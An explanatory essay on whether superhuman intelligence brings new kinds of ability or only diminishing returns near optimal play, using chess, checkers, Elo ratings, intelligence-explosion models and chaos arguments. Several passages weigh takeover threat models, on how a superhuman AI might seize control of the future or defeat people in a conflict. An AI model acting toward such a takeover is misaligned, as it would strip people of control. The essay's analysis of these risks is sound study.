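# Does greater intelligence bring new kinds of ability, or only small gains near the best possible play?

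## The question and the terms it needs

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what greater intelligence would make possible. Some think a system well above the human level could do things that no person or group of people can, and that it would be to humanity roughly what humanity is to chimpanzees. Others think that there is a limit to how well any task can be done, that human experts are already close to that limit in many fields, and that extra intelligence therefore brings smaller and smaller gains. Both sides draw evidence from games, especially chess, poker and Go, because games have fixed rules and clear results, and machines have overtaken the best human players in these three.

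The two positions partly overlap. The page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, grants that intelligence is not a single quantity and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. It argues that these limits need not be close to the human range, so a "clear and qualitative gap" could open above people as one opened above chimpanzees. Someone who believes in a low ceiling on performance can also accept that machines beat everyone at chess. The two sides still disagree about how far the ceiling is above the best human performance, and how much an advantage below it is worth.

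Arguments about AI catastrophe depend on the answer to varying degrees. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lays out the usual case for existential risk ("x-risk") in three steps: people build superhuman systems that pursue goals, those goals turn out badly for humans, and the systems are capable of taking control of the future. The dispute about ceilings concerns the third step, which Grace says might hold in several ways. AI systems might destroy humanity quickly, either because they become exceptionally intelligent or because minds only slightly smarter than ours could find highly destructive ideas. They might also gather power and resources gradually.

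Exceptional heights are possible only if there is a lot of room above the human level. A destructive idea requires only that people have missed something, and gradual accumulation could work with a small, lasting advantage. A low ceiling would therefore weaken the case for catastrophe but not eliminate it, and it would also change the kind of threat. If an AI planned only slightly better than expert strategists, people would recognise its plans as familiar and might hold their own with greater numbers, more money or better information. They might not know what to defend if the AI could do things no human can.

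### Perfect play, headroom and solved games

A ceiling on play has an exact meaning in games without chance or hidden information. A finished game is worth 1 to a player who wins, one half to a player who draws, and 0 to a player who loses. For an unfinished position p, the value v(p) to the player about to move is the largest value of 1 − v(p′) among the positions p′ that a single move can reach. Working backwards from the finished games gives every position a value, including the starting one.

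A move can therefore preserve the value of a position or lower it, but never raise it. A mistake is a move that worsens the result a position allows against the best replies, and perfect play (or the optimum) is play without mistakes. A player improves by making fewer mistakes, and a player who makes none cannot improve further. Games with hidden cards, such as poker, need a different standard, based on how much a strategy could lose to the opponent best suited to beat it.

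People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. The game is a draw with best play, whatever the opening move. If the first player opens in a corner, the second player must reply in the centre to be sure of a draw. Beyond that, players need only a few rules, such as completing their own line, blocking the opponent's, and preventing any move that would create two threats at once. *Flexible Strategy Use in Young Children's Tic-Tac-Toe* (1993), an experimental study, found that children's strategies consist of rules and that children add new rules one at a time. A child who has learned all the necessary rules plays perfectly, and even a far more intelligent opponent can do no better than draw.

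Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. In tic-tac-toe it is zero. For most tasks outside games, nobody knows how large it is. Grace guesses that it is large, but says this is not obvious. Headroom also depends on what counts as human performance. It is smaller if people can use computers, because a person with a computer performs better than a person alone.

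A game is solved when its result under perfect play by both sides is known. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers, or draughts on the 8 × 8 board, is a draw. Checkers was then the largest popular game to have been solved. The paper distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result but no strategy for achieving it, a weak solution adds a strategy from the starting position, and a strong solution covers every position that can arise. The paper's solution is a weak one, a program that never loses with either colour.

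Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to examine one by one. Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the exact value of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They also searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached positions in that database. The forward search could skip most positions, because proving that a player can hold a draw takes only one adequate reply to each move by the opponent. It examined roughly 10^14 positions, about one in five million of the total.

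Before the proof, Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player who ever lived, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. Those few losses put no limit on how many mistakes he made, because a loss reveals only mistakes that an opponent managed to punish. Counting defeats can therefore make human play look closer to perfect than it is. In 1992 Tinsley narrowly beat their program, Chinook, in a title match. Illness ended the 1994 rematch, which left open the question of who was better. By 1996, they report, Chinook was much stronger than all human players. The magazine Discover quoted Schaeffer as saying that no living person could win a game against the full program, though someone who played a perfect game might draw.

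Perfect play is also limited as a yardstick because a player who never errs is safe from defeat but does not necessarily take the most points from weaker opponents. In a drawn position, several moves may preserve the draw, and the definition treats them as equal even if one of them sets a problem that few people can solve. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) addresses this for another solved board game. Its program ranks drawing moves by how difficult they are likely to make the opponent's task, which gives it a better chance of beating a fallible player than a program that uses only the value of each position.

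Other games are less completely solved. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) announced a computational proof that Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, is also a draw. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions and expected it to stay unsolved for a long time. Computers have established the exact value of chess positions with up to seven pieces, including kings, but any statement about headroom in the full game is an estimate.

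### Elo ratings and expected score

Where nobody knows the optimum, players can still measure themselves against each other. The usual instrument is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. It is a number for playing strength, set so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. The expected score is the average result per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a player with a rating lead of D points,

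expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. After each game, the rating changes in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected scores. Under the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, a top player who draws against someone rated 400 points lower loses about 4 points.

An expected score differs from a chance of winning because it counts a draw as half a win. A score of 0.91 over 100 games could come from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, reports results from a set of more than seven million games. When White is rated 2500 and Black 2300, White wins 69.3% of the time, draws 17.3% and loses 13.4%, which gives an expected score of 0.78. Milvang also found that draws become more common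 as players get stronger, rising from 22% of games at an average rating of 1800 to 40% at 2400.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 100 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of skill or computing adds less to the result than the one before. The middle column fits that description: the first 400 points of lead add 0.41 to the expected score, the next 400 add 0.08, and the 400 after that add less than 0.01. But in the right-hand column, which measures the same progress, every 400 points multiply the ratio by ten. The middle column flattens because no one can score more than 1 against a given opponent. It would flatten even in a game with unlimited room for skill, so the flattening is not evidence that players are nearing perfect play.

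Actual results follow the curve only roughly. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, examined 1.54 million games and found that in the 836 where one player led by exactly 400 rating points, that player scored 88.2%. FIDE's printed table (2023) gives 92% for the same lead. Across the whole data set, favourites scored less than their ratings implied, as if true differences in strength were about five sixths of the published ones. In March 2024 FIDE raised the ratings of players below 2000, compressing that part of the scale, to bring predictions back into line with results. Small discrepancies between ratings and scores therefore deserve little weight.

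Ratings are also relative. FIDE's regulations call the scale arbitrary, and the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of seminar notes, likewise explains that ratings come from differences between opponents. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any predicted result. A rating therefore shows where a player stands relative to other players, but finding how far that player is from perfect play takes more evidence.

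### What "qualitatively new" may mean

In the strict sense, a "qualitatively new ability" means success at something nobody could do before, rather than doing the same thing better. Solving checkers is an example. Grandmasters had conjectured for decades that the game was a draw, but no person could have carried out the search that proved it.

People also use the phrase for ideas that others cannot follow. One checkers position with ten pieces is a forced win that takes 279 moves, counting both sides, to demonstrate. Anyone can check that each move is legal, but a person might watch the whole sequence without understanding why it works or being able to say when the game was decided. Such cases come in degrees, because an idea that nobody would have found may become clear once somebody explains it.

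Often, though, the phrase refers to a much higher rate of success at a familiar task. A player whose score against an opponent rises from 0.50 to 0.91 is doing the same thing with better results. Such a rise does not by itself show that the player has unintelligible ideas or can do something that was once impossible.

A higher success rate can still amount to something close to a new ability when a task has many steps. Suppose a project has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and their outcomes are independent. Someone who succeeds at 90% of steps will complete the project about once in 38,000 attempts, while someone who succeeds at 99% will complete it more than once in three. The second person is only somewhat more reliable at each step, but has a useful ability to finish projects that the first practically lacks. Disputes about whether an ability is "new" can therefore depend on whether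 people count steps or finished projects.

### Quality of performance and the result of a contest

The quality of a performance is how good it is regardless of the opponent. The University at Buffalo notes describe several measures of it in chess, including how often a player's moves match a strong program's first choice and how far, on average, they fall short of that program's best move. The result of a contest depends on the difference in quality between two performances, and a small difference can decide it.

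In an invented game, each side plays 40 moves, the first mistake loses, and a game without mistakes is a draw. One player gets 99% of moves right and the other 98%. The more accurate player still wins about twice as often as they lose (47% of games versus 24%) and has an expected score of 0.62.

If both players become a hundred times more accurate, one errs on 1 move in 10,000 and the other on 2. The better player still wins two thirds of the decisive games, but nearly 99% of games are draws, so the better player's expected score drops to 0.502. If the rules instead require the players to replay every draw until somebody errs, the better player scores about two thirds at either level of accuracy. The value of a small lead near the optimum therefore depends on whether the contest allows draws, as well as on the players' skill.

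## The view that greater intelligence brings new kinds of ability

People who think a mind could be far more capable than humans usually reason in three steps. First, modest changes in the brain separated humans from other apes. Second, the human brain was limited by energy, skull size and the speed of neurons, which have little to do with how well a mind could work. Third, a much more intelligent mind might therefore have options that nobody can list in advance. The first two steps are claims about biology, while the third claims that the world contains useful options people have missed.

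### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His forecast that somebody would probably build one in the twentieth century (quoted on the website organism.earth) did not come true, but the argument does not depend on the date.

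How far ability rises depends on how much each generation of machines improves on the last. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability and every later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds two units, however many generations follow. If instead each redesign adds at least as much as the one before, ability keeps rising until something else stops it.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats this as the main open question and sketches three answers. In an "intelligence fizzle", ability grows only with the logarithm of the effort invested, so reinvesting the gains adds almost nothing. With 1,000 units of effort and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908, the second 6.915, and the third is the same to three decimal places. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy. In an "intelligence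 explosion", a single system improves itself quickly enough to outpace everyone else. Yudkowsky considers the last likely.

He illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, though he says he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. If each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, the reaction dies away. In the 1942 reactor the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for the book he wrote with Nate Soares, uses the same comparison to argue that smooth, gradual progress can still lead to an abrupt change in results.

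The idea of an intelligence explosion concerns how fast machines might improve, not what they could eventually do. Machines could improve very quickly and then stop at a low limit, or improve slowly and still gain abilities that no person has. Good also takes for granted that machines have a lot of room to improve.

### Quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (reported in Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*). A superintelligence could take three forms. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do, a collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively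 smarter".

That last definition is not very informative without Bostrom's examples. Some animals cannot reach human abilities even after intensive training by humans. Some people have specific deficits, such as difficulty with social situations, that limit what they can do in one area. Sotala points out that in these cases the less able mind has the same opportunity to observe and learn but cannot make the same use of it. This suggests a practical test: a difference is one of quality if more time, teaching and information do not close it.

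By that test, speed alone would not be enough. Good supposed that computer components might run a million times faster than the brain's. A person who thought that much faster would get through a thousand years of thought in under nine hours. They could finish projects that now take longer than a lifetime. That is a new ability in one sense, but an ordinary person with enough time could reach all the same ideas. Yudkowsky agrees that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences, and he expects better ways of thinking to matter more than faster thinking.

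### Why biology may set no ceiling

The first argument that better ways of thinking are possible comes from evolution. Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, or ways of processing information, rather than to size. Natural selection produced those improvements over about five million years through random mutation, without foresight. If the returns to intelligence diminished steeply, each improvement should have taken much longer than the one before. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this in the fossil record, though he admits it is hard to measure.

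Yudkowsky finds further evidence in the brain's use of energy. The human brain consumes about 20% of the body's supply. A mutation might let it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, animals with smaller brains that used less energy would then leave more offspring, and brains would shrink. The brains of human ancestors grew instead, so he concludes that extra thinking was still worth the energy it used. Economists call the same pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may buy so much more of it that their total spending rises.

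The evidence from evolution has two weaknesses. Natural selection favors surviving offspring, and a brain that helps its owner raise more children need not open up new fields of science. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in more than individual intelligence. Humans are far more numerous, and language lets them build on each other's discoveries. Yudkowsky raises the possibility that language was a one-time gain, in which case further improvements to the brain might bring much less.

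*Plenty of room above us*, an essay on a website about the intelligence explosion, calls the human level of intelligence "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker". Human brains have physical limits that computers don't. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, about four million times slower than signals in a machine, and brain size is restricted because a baby's head must fit through its mother's birth canal.

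The limit on skull size is less convincing than the limit on neuron speed. Yudkowsky himself doubts that human heads are as large as they could be, since some people have larger heads than average and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He infers that recent evolution has not strongly favored bigger brains, perhaps because extra thinking no longer produced more offspring. Nor does a bigger brain guarantee greater intelligence: *The Physical Limits to Genius*, in Scientific American, reports that a cow is no smarter than a mouse, though its brain is over 100 times the size. Faster neurons would overcome the speed limit, but they would produce a speed superintelligence rather than a quality one.

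People perform some simple mental tasks awkwardly, which is better evidence for room above the human level. Most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. People play chess with visual systems that evolved to recognise predators, and they program computers with brains that evolved for very different work. Yudkowsky takes such facts as signs of "great visible headroom". He adds that there is no known reason why building a better mind should suddenly become much harder just above the human level.

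Natural selection would have stopped improving the human brain wherever the disadvantages of a better one outweighed the benefits to its owner. It would be a coincidence if that point were also the limit of what any mind could do. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that every physical quantity known to science is finite, so intelligence is probably finite too, and he asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But a finite limit could still be far above human intelligence.

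The biological argument therefore gives good reason to think that better minds than ours are possible, but it doesn't show how much they would gain at a particular task. That also depends on how much room for improvement the task leaves. Human neurons are just as slow when people play tic-tac-toe, but a better mind would gain nothing there because people can already play it perfectly.

### Options that nobody can list

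People who hold this view expect the largest gains in tasks where nobody can list all the options, which include most tasks outside games. *General intelligence*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of bees and beavers, which build hives and dams by instinct. A person can look at both and imagine a huge dam reinforced with a honeycomb structure, which neither animal could have listed as something to build. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people in the eleventh century could not have predicted what people in the twenty-first can do, even though their brains are much the same.

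He also argues that unknown options should, on average, favour the more intelligent side. Suppose there are ten unknown techniques, each equally likely to bring a gain or a loss of one unit. Someone who picks one at random gains nothing on average, but someone who can tell the good techniques from the bad gains one unit unless all ten are bad, which happens about once in a thousand cases. The chance that at least one technique is worth having rises with the number of unknown techniques.

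Greater intelligence can bring new kinds of ability only if useful unknown options exist and the more intelligent side can recognise them. Kelly doubts that thinking alone is enough to recognise them. Learning how cells age requires experiments on living cells, which take months or years. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a particle collider. A more intelligent researcher could choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but would still have to wait for the results.

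Fields may differ in whether they contain options that people have never thought of. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the physics of energy, for example, is so well understood that whatever a superintelligence built would probably be something people had at least considered, such as fusion power or superconducting cables. In that case, a superintelligence might succeed where people had failed by carrying out an idea they already had.

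Yudkowsky grants that people seem able to understand every future technology they can currently imagine, but he doesn't regard this as strong evidence that greater powers of abstraction would be useless. People can hardly imagine a technology that depends on concepts they can't grasp, so any list they make will leave such technologies out.

But this reply works equally well whether or not such technologies exist. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an argument nothing could defeat is not sensitive to the facts. He says his case does not rely on unknown options, and he mentions evidence that can rule some of them out. For instance, if faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why no other civilisation has visited Earth. A claim that a superintelligence could do "almost anything" therefore deserves less confidence than a claim about a particular field in which people have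 already overlooked important options.

### Predicting the result without the moves

People on this side often use chess to explain how someone can expect to lose to a plan they cannot describe. An amateur playing a strong engine (a chess-playing program) can predict that the engine will win, but cannot reliably predict its moves. An amateur who could do that would be as strong as the engine, because they could play those moves themselves.

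It is much easier to predict that Stockfish, a chess engine, will beat a human than to predict its moves. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the engine a rating of 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. By the Elo formula, that lead gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.991, or about 110 points won for each point lost. Against an amateur rated 1500, the formula gives more than 300,000 points won for each point lost. These numbers are rough, since nobody has played enough games across such wide gaps to check them, but no one doubts that Stockfish would win. An amateur who could guess half of its moves would have only about one chance in a trillion of guessing 40 in a row.

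The example shows that someone can reasonably predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Being unable to think of how an AI would defeat us therefore doesn't show that it couldn't. However, the amateur is confident because they know that the engine's moves are meant to win the game and that engines have beaten players far stronger than the amateur. People may lack a comparable record for a new kind of AI system in a new kind of conflict, and may be less sure what the system is aiming for.

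Chess is also a contest of skill from nearly equal positions. Both players start with the same pieces, see the whole board and move in turn. In a conflict between people and an AI system, people might start with most of the money, the weapons and control of the electricity supply, and luck might affect the outcome. In handicap chess, where the stronger player starts without some of the pieces, the amateur's prediction becomes less certain as the handicap grows. Another difference could favour the AI. Every chess player knows all the legal moves, but in a real conflict one side might do something the other had never considered.

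Chess victories do not by themselves demonstrate a new kind of ability, since a chess engine may win by choosing good moves more often. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that some people understand certain positions better than Stockfish does, yet Stockfish still beats them. The essay concludes that an AI system might likewise win a struggle for control of the future without being better than people at everything. This argument makes the danger more plausible, but it also means that the danger does not require a difference in kind like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

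### Whether intelligence is a single scale

Talk of a mind "above" ours suggests a scale that ranks animals, people and machines. Kelly denies that such a scale exists. He writes that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and that squirrels can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which people cannot. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the computer scientist Ernest Davis's paper Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence as another example of this criticism.

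The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this view most fully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. Anyone can combine scores across them into a single number, but someone else can choose equally reasonable weights and get a different ranking.

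Suppose system A scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in vision, while system B scores 5 and 6. If the two subjects count equally, A is ahead by 6 to 5.5. If vision counts double, B is ahead by about 5.7 to 5. There is no fact about which is smarter overall. But a system C that scores 9 and 8 is ahead of B whatever the weights, because it is better at both subjects.

Yudkowsky and Soares's reply on the website for If Anyone Builds It relies on cases like C. They concede that intelligence is not one quantity, but point out that the same is true among animals, and humans still went to the Moon while chimpanzees did not. Another page on the site, *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, adds that chimpanzees have many impressive skills and still seem not to be "on our level". The concession dates back to at least 2002, when Yudkowsky described general intelligence in *Levels of Organization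 in General Intelligence* as a system of many specialised processes that depend on each other.

The reply refutes the claim that no mind could meaningfully outclass ours. One mind can be better than another at everything that matters in a particular contest, even if there is no universal scale for comparing minds. For example, squirrels remember the locations of acorns better than people do, but this does not help them stop people from cutting down a forest.

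It does not answer other parts of the objection. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is a single case, which proves that wide gaps can occur but not that there is another one above us. Without a scale, the claim that AI would be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees has no exact meaning. It can describe an outcome in which one side has no real chance of competing with the other, but it is not a measurement we can use to predict what comes next.

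Kelly also argues that a mind cannot be the best at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. This is a serious point when resources are fixed, since a brain with a set supply of energy must devote less to one ability to devote more to another. A computer system can have a larger supply and use many specialised programs, so it could in principle improve at several things at once. Kelly thinks no single machine will ever outperform people at everything they do, but trade-offs between abilities do not prove this.

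People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern g. In a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that "superintelligence" is not a coherent idea. Aaronson's account of the debate mentions the writer Sarah Constantin's response that Pinker himself had defended the validity of g, which makes it harder for him to say that general intelligence means nothing. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a correlation found in one species need not apply to minds built differently, and a machine may do very well on an intelligence test while lacking abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

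They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If they are right, no system may ever meet Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, which requires far exceeding human performance in virtually all domains. New kinds of ability could still appear in some domains. Kelly expects people to build minds that think in ways found nowhere in nature, and to use them to solve problems that human intelligence alone cannot. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about whether such abilities would combine in one system that could overpower us.

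### What the view predicts

Yudkowsky asked people on every side of the debate to state how much ability they expected from a given investment and which possibilities they thought past observations had ruled out. A machine could beat the world chess champion even if the ceiling on ability were low. The two views predict different things after the machine has passed the best human.

If play far better than that of the best humans is possible, machines in complex games should keep improving well beyond the level of the human champion. That improvement should also have practical benefits, such as letting the machine win from worse and worse starting positions. If the best humans are already near the optimum, stronger machines should soon be drawing with each other, and a small advantage at the start should be enough to keep a good human player from losing to them.

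If greater intelligence brings new kinds of ability, it should sometimes produce ideas that experts had not considered or had rejected, and some of these should remain hard to understand even after study. A machine that only avoided human mistakes would also win, but experts would recognise nearly all of its moves as ones they might have played when playing well.

If this view is right, some differences in ability among animals should remain even after training. The view would gain support if the history of intelligence contained several jumps in ability, since a single jump might have come from acquiring language. Outside games, the clearest support would come from AI systems that succeed at tasks no person or group has managed, using information that people also had. Results that people could have reached with more time or staff would be weaker evidence. The view would lose support if AI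 systems repeatedly became slightly better than the best people and then stopped improving, in fields where luck and missing information don't explain why they stopped.

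## The view that returns shrink near the optimum

People who expect little from intelligence above the human level give four different reasons, often without distinguishing them. Some tasks leave no room for improvement. Where there is room, each further gain may take far more computing than the last. Long-range plans fail because small errors in the starting information grow. And some outcomes depend partly on chance, which no skill removes. Each reason can hold without the others. For example, it might be possible to play chess much better than the best players do, but improving might require so much computing that nobody gets far. And nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, even though it is easy to analyse completely.

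### Ceilings on particular tasks

Grace sorts tasks by how much headroom they seem to have. In some, people know what the best result looks like and already come close to it. Her examples include tic-tac-toe and the Rubik's cube, which machines can't solve much more reliably than people can. In others, people have already gained most of the value. If forks are 95% as good as they can be, a designer who improves them twice as fast still adds almost nothing to each fork. Still other tasks have little headroom because they become intractable just beyond what people can do now. Grace thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

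Like Yudkowsky, Grace expects a lot of room for improvement where people use clumsy methods, as they do in mental arithmetic. She says she thinks about macroeconomics with her intuitions about water, and a mind built for the subject might do better. She also sees room where thinking is the slow part of a job and finishing sooner is valuable. Chess may be another case if perfect play is far above anything yet seen, but she says she doesn't know whether it is.

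Competition is harder to classify. A lead over an opponent keeps its value however good both sides become, because whoever is ahead wins the prize. But if both sides improve equally, neither gains anything. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with everything else unchanged. A machine could beat people in such a contest without gaining more from it than people did.

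A ceiling on one task need not limit what a mind can achieve, because it can often switch to another task that serves the same goal. A candle maker in 1800 may have had little room to improve candles, but electric lamps later gave far more light than any candle could. The writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives the example of self-driving cars, which may see less well than human drivers but can carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The rules of tic-tac-toe don't allow such a switch, so games can make ceilings look more important than they are elsewhere. This argument only works if a better substitute exists, and for some goals there may be none.

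In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers limits on intelligence as a whole. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose an unbalanced game, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. Progress could also stop much lower, at the limits of a type of chip, a type of algorithm or the training data. If a machine stalled at one of those lower limits, that would not be evidence that people are near the optimum.

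### The rising cost of each gain

In a 2018 blog post, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) showed a graph of more than 30 years of progress in computer chess. The programs' Elo ratings rose in nearly a straight line, while computing power grew exponentially, by about 60% a year, and the algorithms improved at a similar pace.

A logarithm describes this pattern. If C is the amount of computing and R is the rating, then

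R = a + b log₂ C,

and each doubling of computing adds the same b points. Ten doublings multiply the computing by 1,024 but add only ten times as many points as one doubling does.

The post's author then considers what would happen if designing machines worked the same way. In Good's intelligence explosion, a machine improves faster as its intelligence, I, rises. The simplest version is dI/dt = kI, where dI/dt is the speed at which intelligence grows and k is a constant, which gives exponential growth. If the speed rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then dI/dt = k log I. Growth still accelerates, but making the machine ten times more intelligent adds only a fixed amount to its speed of improvement. After a long time T, intelligence is roughly proportional to T log T, so it grows only slightly faster than linearly.

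The table gives the time, in arbitrary units, that each tenfold rise in intelligence takes under three rules. All three start at an intelligence of 10 and at the same speed.

| Rise in intelligence | Speed proportional to I | Speed proportional to log I | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 10 | 24 | 39 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 10 | 147 | 391 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 | 1,069 | 3,909 |

The author finds it "very plausible" that machine design has returns like those in chess, but says nobody can know for sure. He puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

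The argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure of strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A steady rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in strength. If each doubling of computing adds 60 Elo points, it multiplies strength by about 1.41, so strength grows as the square root of computing. If machine design followed the same square-root rule, intelligence would grow with the square of time, which is much faster than T log T but still slower than exponential. The chess data fit both the logarithmic and the square-root descriptions, and neither scale measures how good a machine would be at designing its successor.

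Gwern answers a related group of arguments from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work a problem requires grows with its size. The writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence. Gwern replies that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing, but an AI could use more hardware or take longer if the next improvement were harder.

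Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, meaning differences in speed that don't depend on the size of the problem. One system can run thousands of times faster than another even if the work grows just as steeply for both. A thousandfold speed-up allows problems about 32 times larger if the work grows with the square of the problem's size, but only about ten more items if the work doubles with each added item.

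However, few practical problems need an exact answer. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of a hard problem, but Gwern cites a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation than the worst case requires.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that an all-powerful AI is implausible because there are too many possibilities to search. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 possible answers of 500 words, far too many for any computer to compare. Language models still write useful answers because, as Heylighen explains, they choose a plausible continuation at each step instead of searching through every complete answer. The size of the search rules out perfection, but a machine could still be much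 better than people, who can't search exhaustively either.

Gwern's other main reply is that small gains can have large effects. In 2016 the chess engine Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, who may be the strongest human player in history, had peaked at about 2882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. Gwern treats this as its chance of winning each game and calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping company with thin profit margins could gain a major advantage by removing the last 1–2% of waste from its planning.

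In these examples, the reward depends on being ahead of someone else or on an advantage that accumulates. Otherwise, as with a slightly better fork, a small improvement brings only a small reward. Progress can also be fast even if it accelerates slowly. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade's progress.

### Chaos and long-range plans

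In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that an advantage in processing information matters less the further ahead someone plans. They expect AI to surpass people in many creative and technical fields, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that it would have the same advantage in leading a company or a country. They loosely call large systems with many interacting people chaotic, meaning that small differences at the start can lead to very different results.

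A standard formula shows why better information helps so little in a chaotic system. Suppose an error in the starting measurement grows exponentially at rate k, and a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerable limit. The prediction horizon, or how far ahead the forecast remains useful, is

T = (1/k) ln(tolerance / initial error).

When errors grow exponentially at rate k, they double every 0.69/k units of time. A measurement that is a thousand times more accurate extends the prediction horizon by (ln 1,000)/k, or 6.9/k, which is only about ten doubling times. If errors double every two days, a thousandfold improvement adds 20 days and a millionfold improvement adds 40.

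A more intelligent forecaster might reduce the initial error with better instruments and other errors with a better model of the system. But k is a property of the system, so nobody can lower it just by thinking harder.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this with weather forecasts, which have improved greatly with technology but are still much less accurate at longer range. At long enough range, complex models do no better than simple rules of thumb. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom they quote, advises forecasters to concentrate on questions of medium difficulty, because simple rules can answer the easiest questions and even sophisticated methods fail on the hardest.

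It is unclear how well the comparison applies to business and politics, since nobody has a reliable value of k for a company. Chaotic systems also have predictable features. No one can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next July, but July will probably be warmer than January. A strategist can rely on similar regularities, such as money and allies being useful in most situations, without predicting a long chain of events.

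Barak and Edelman imagine two ways a company could use AI. An AI adviser suggests decisions, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains how each would improve something people can measure. People then decide. An AI chief executive follows a long-term strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because of how a huge number of possible replies play out. The owners would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman expect the adviser to be more useful because unforeseen events make elaborate strategies less valuable, and they find some support in Swedish data on leaders' test scores.

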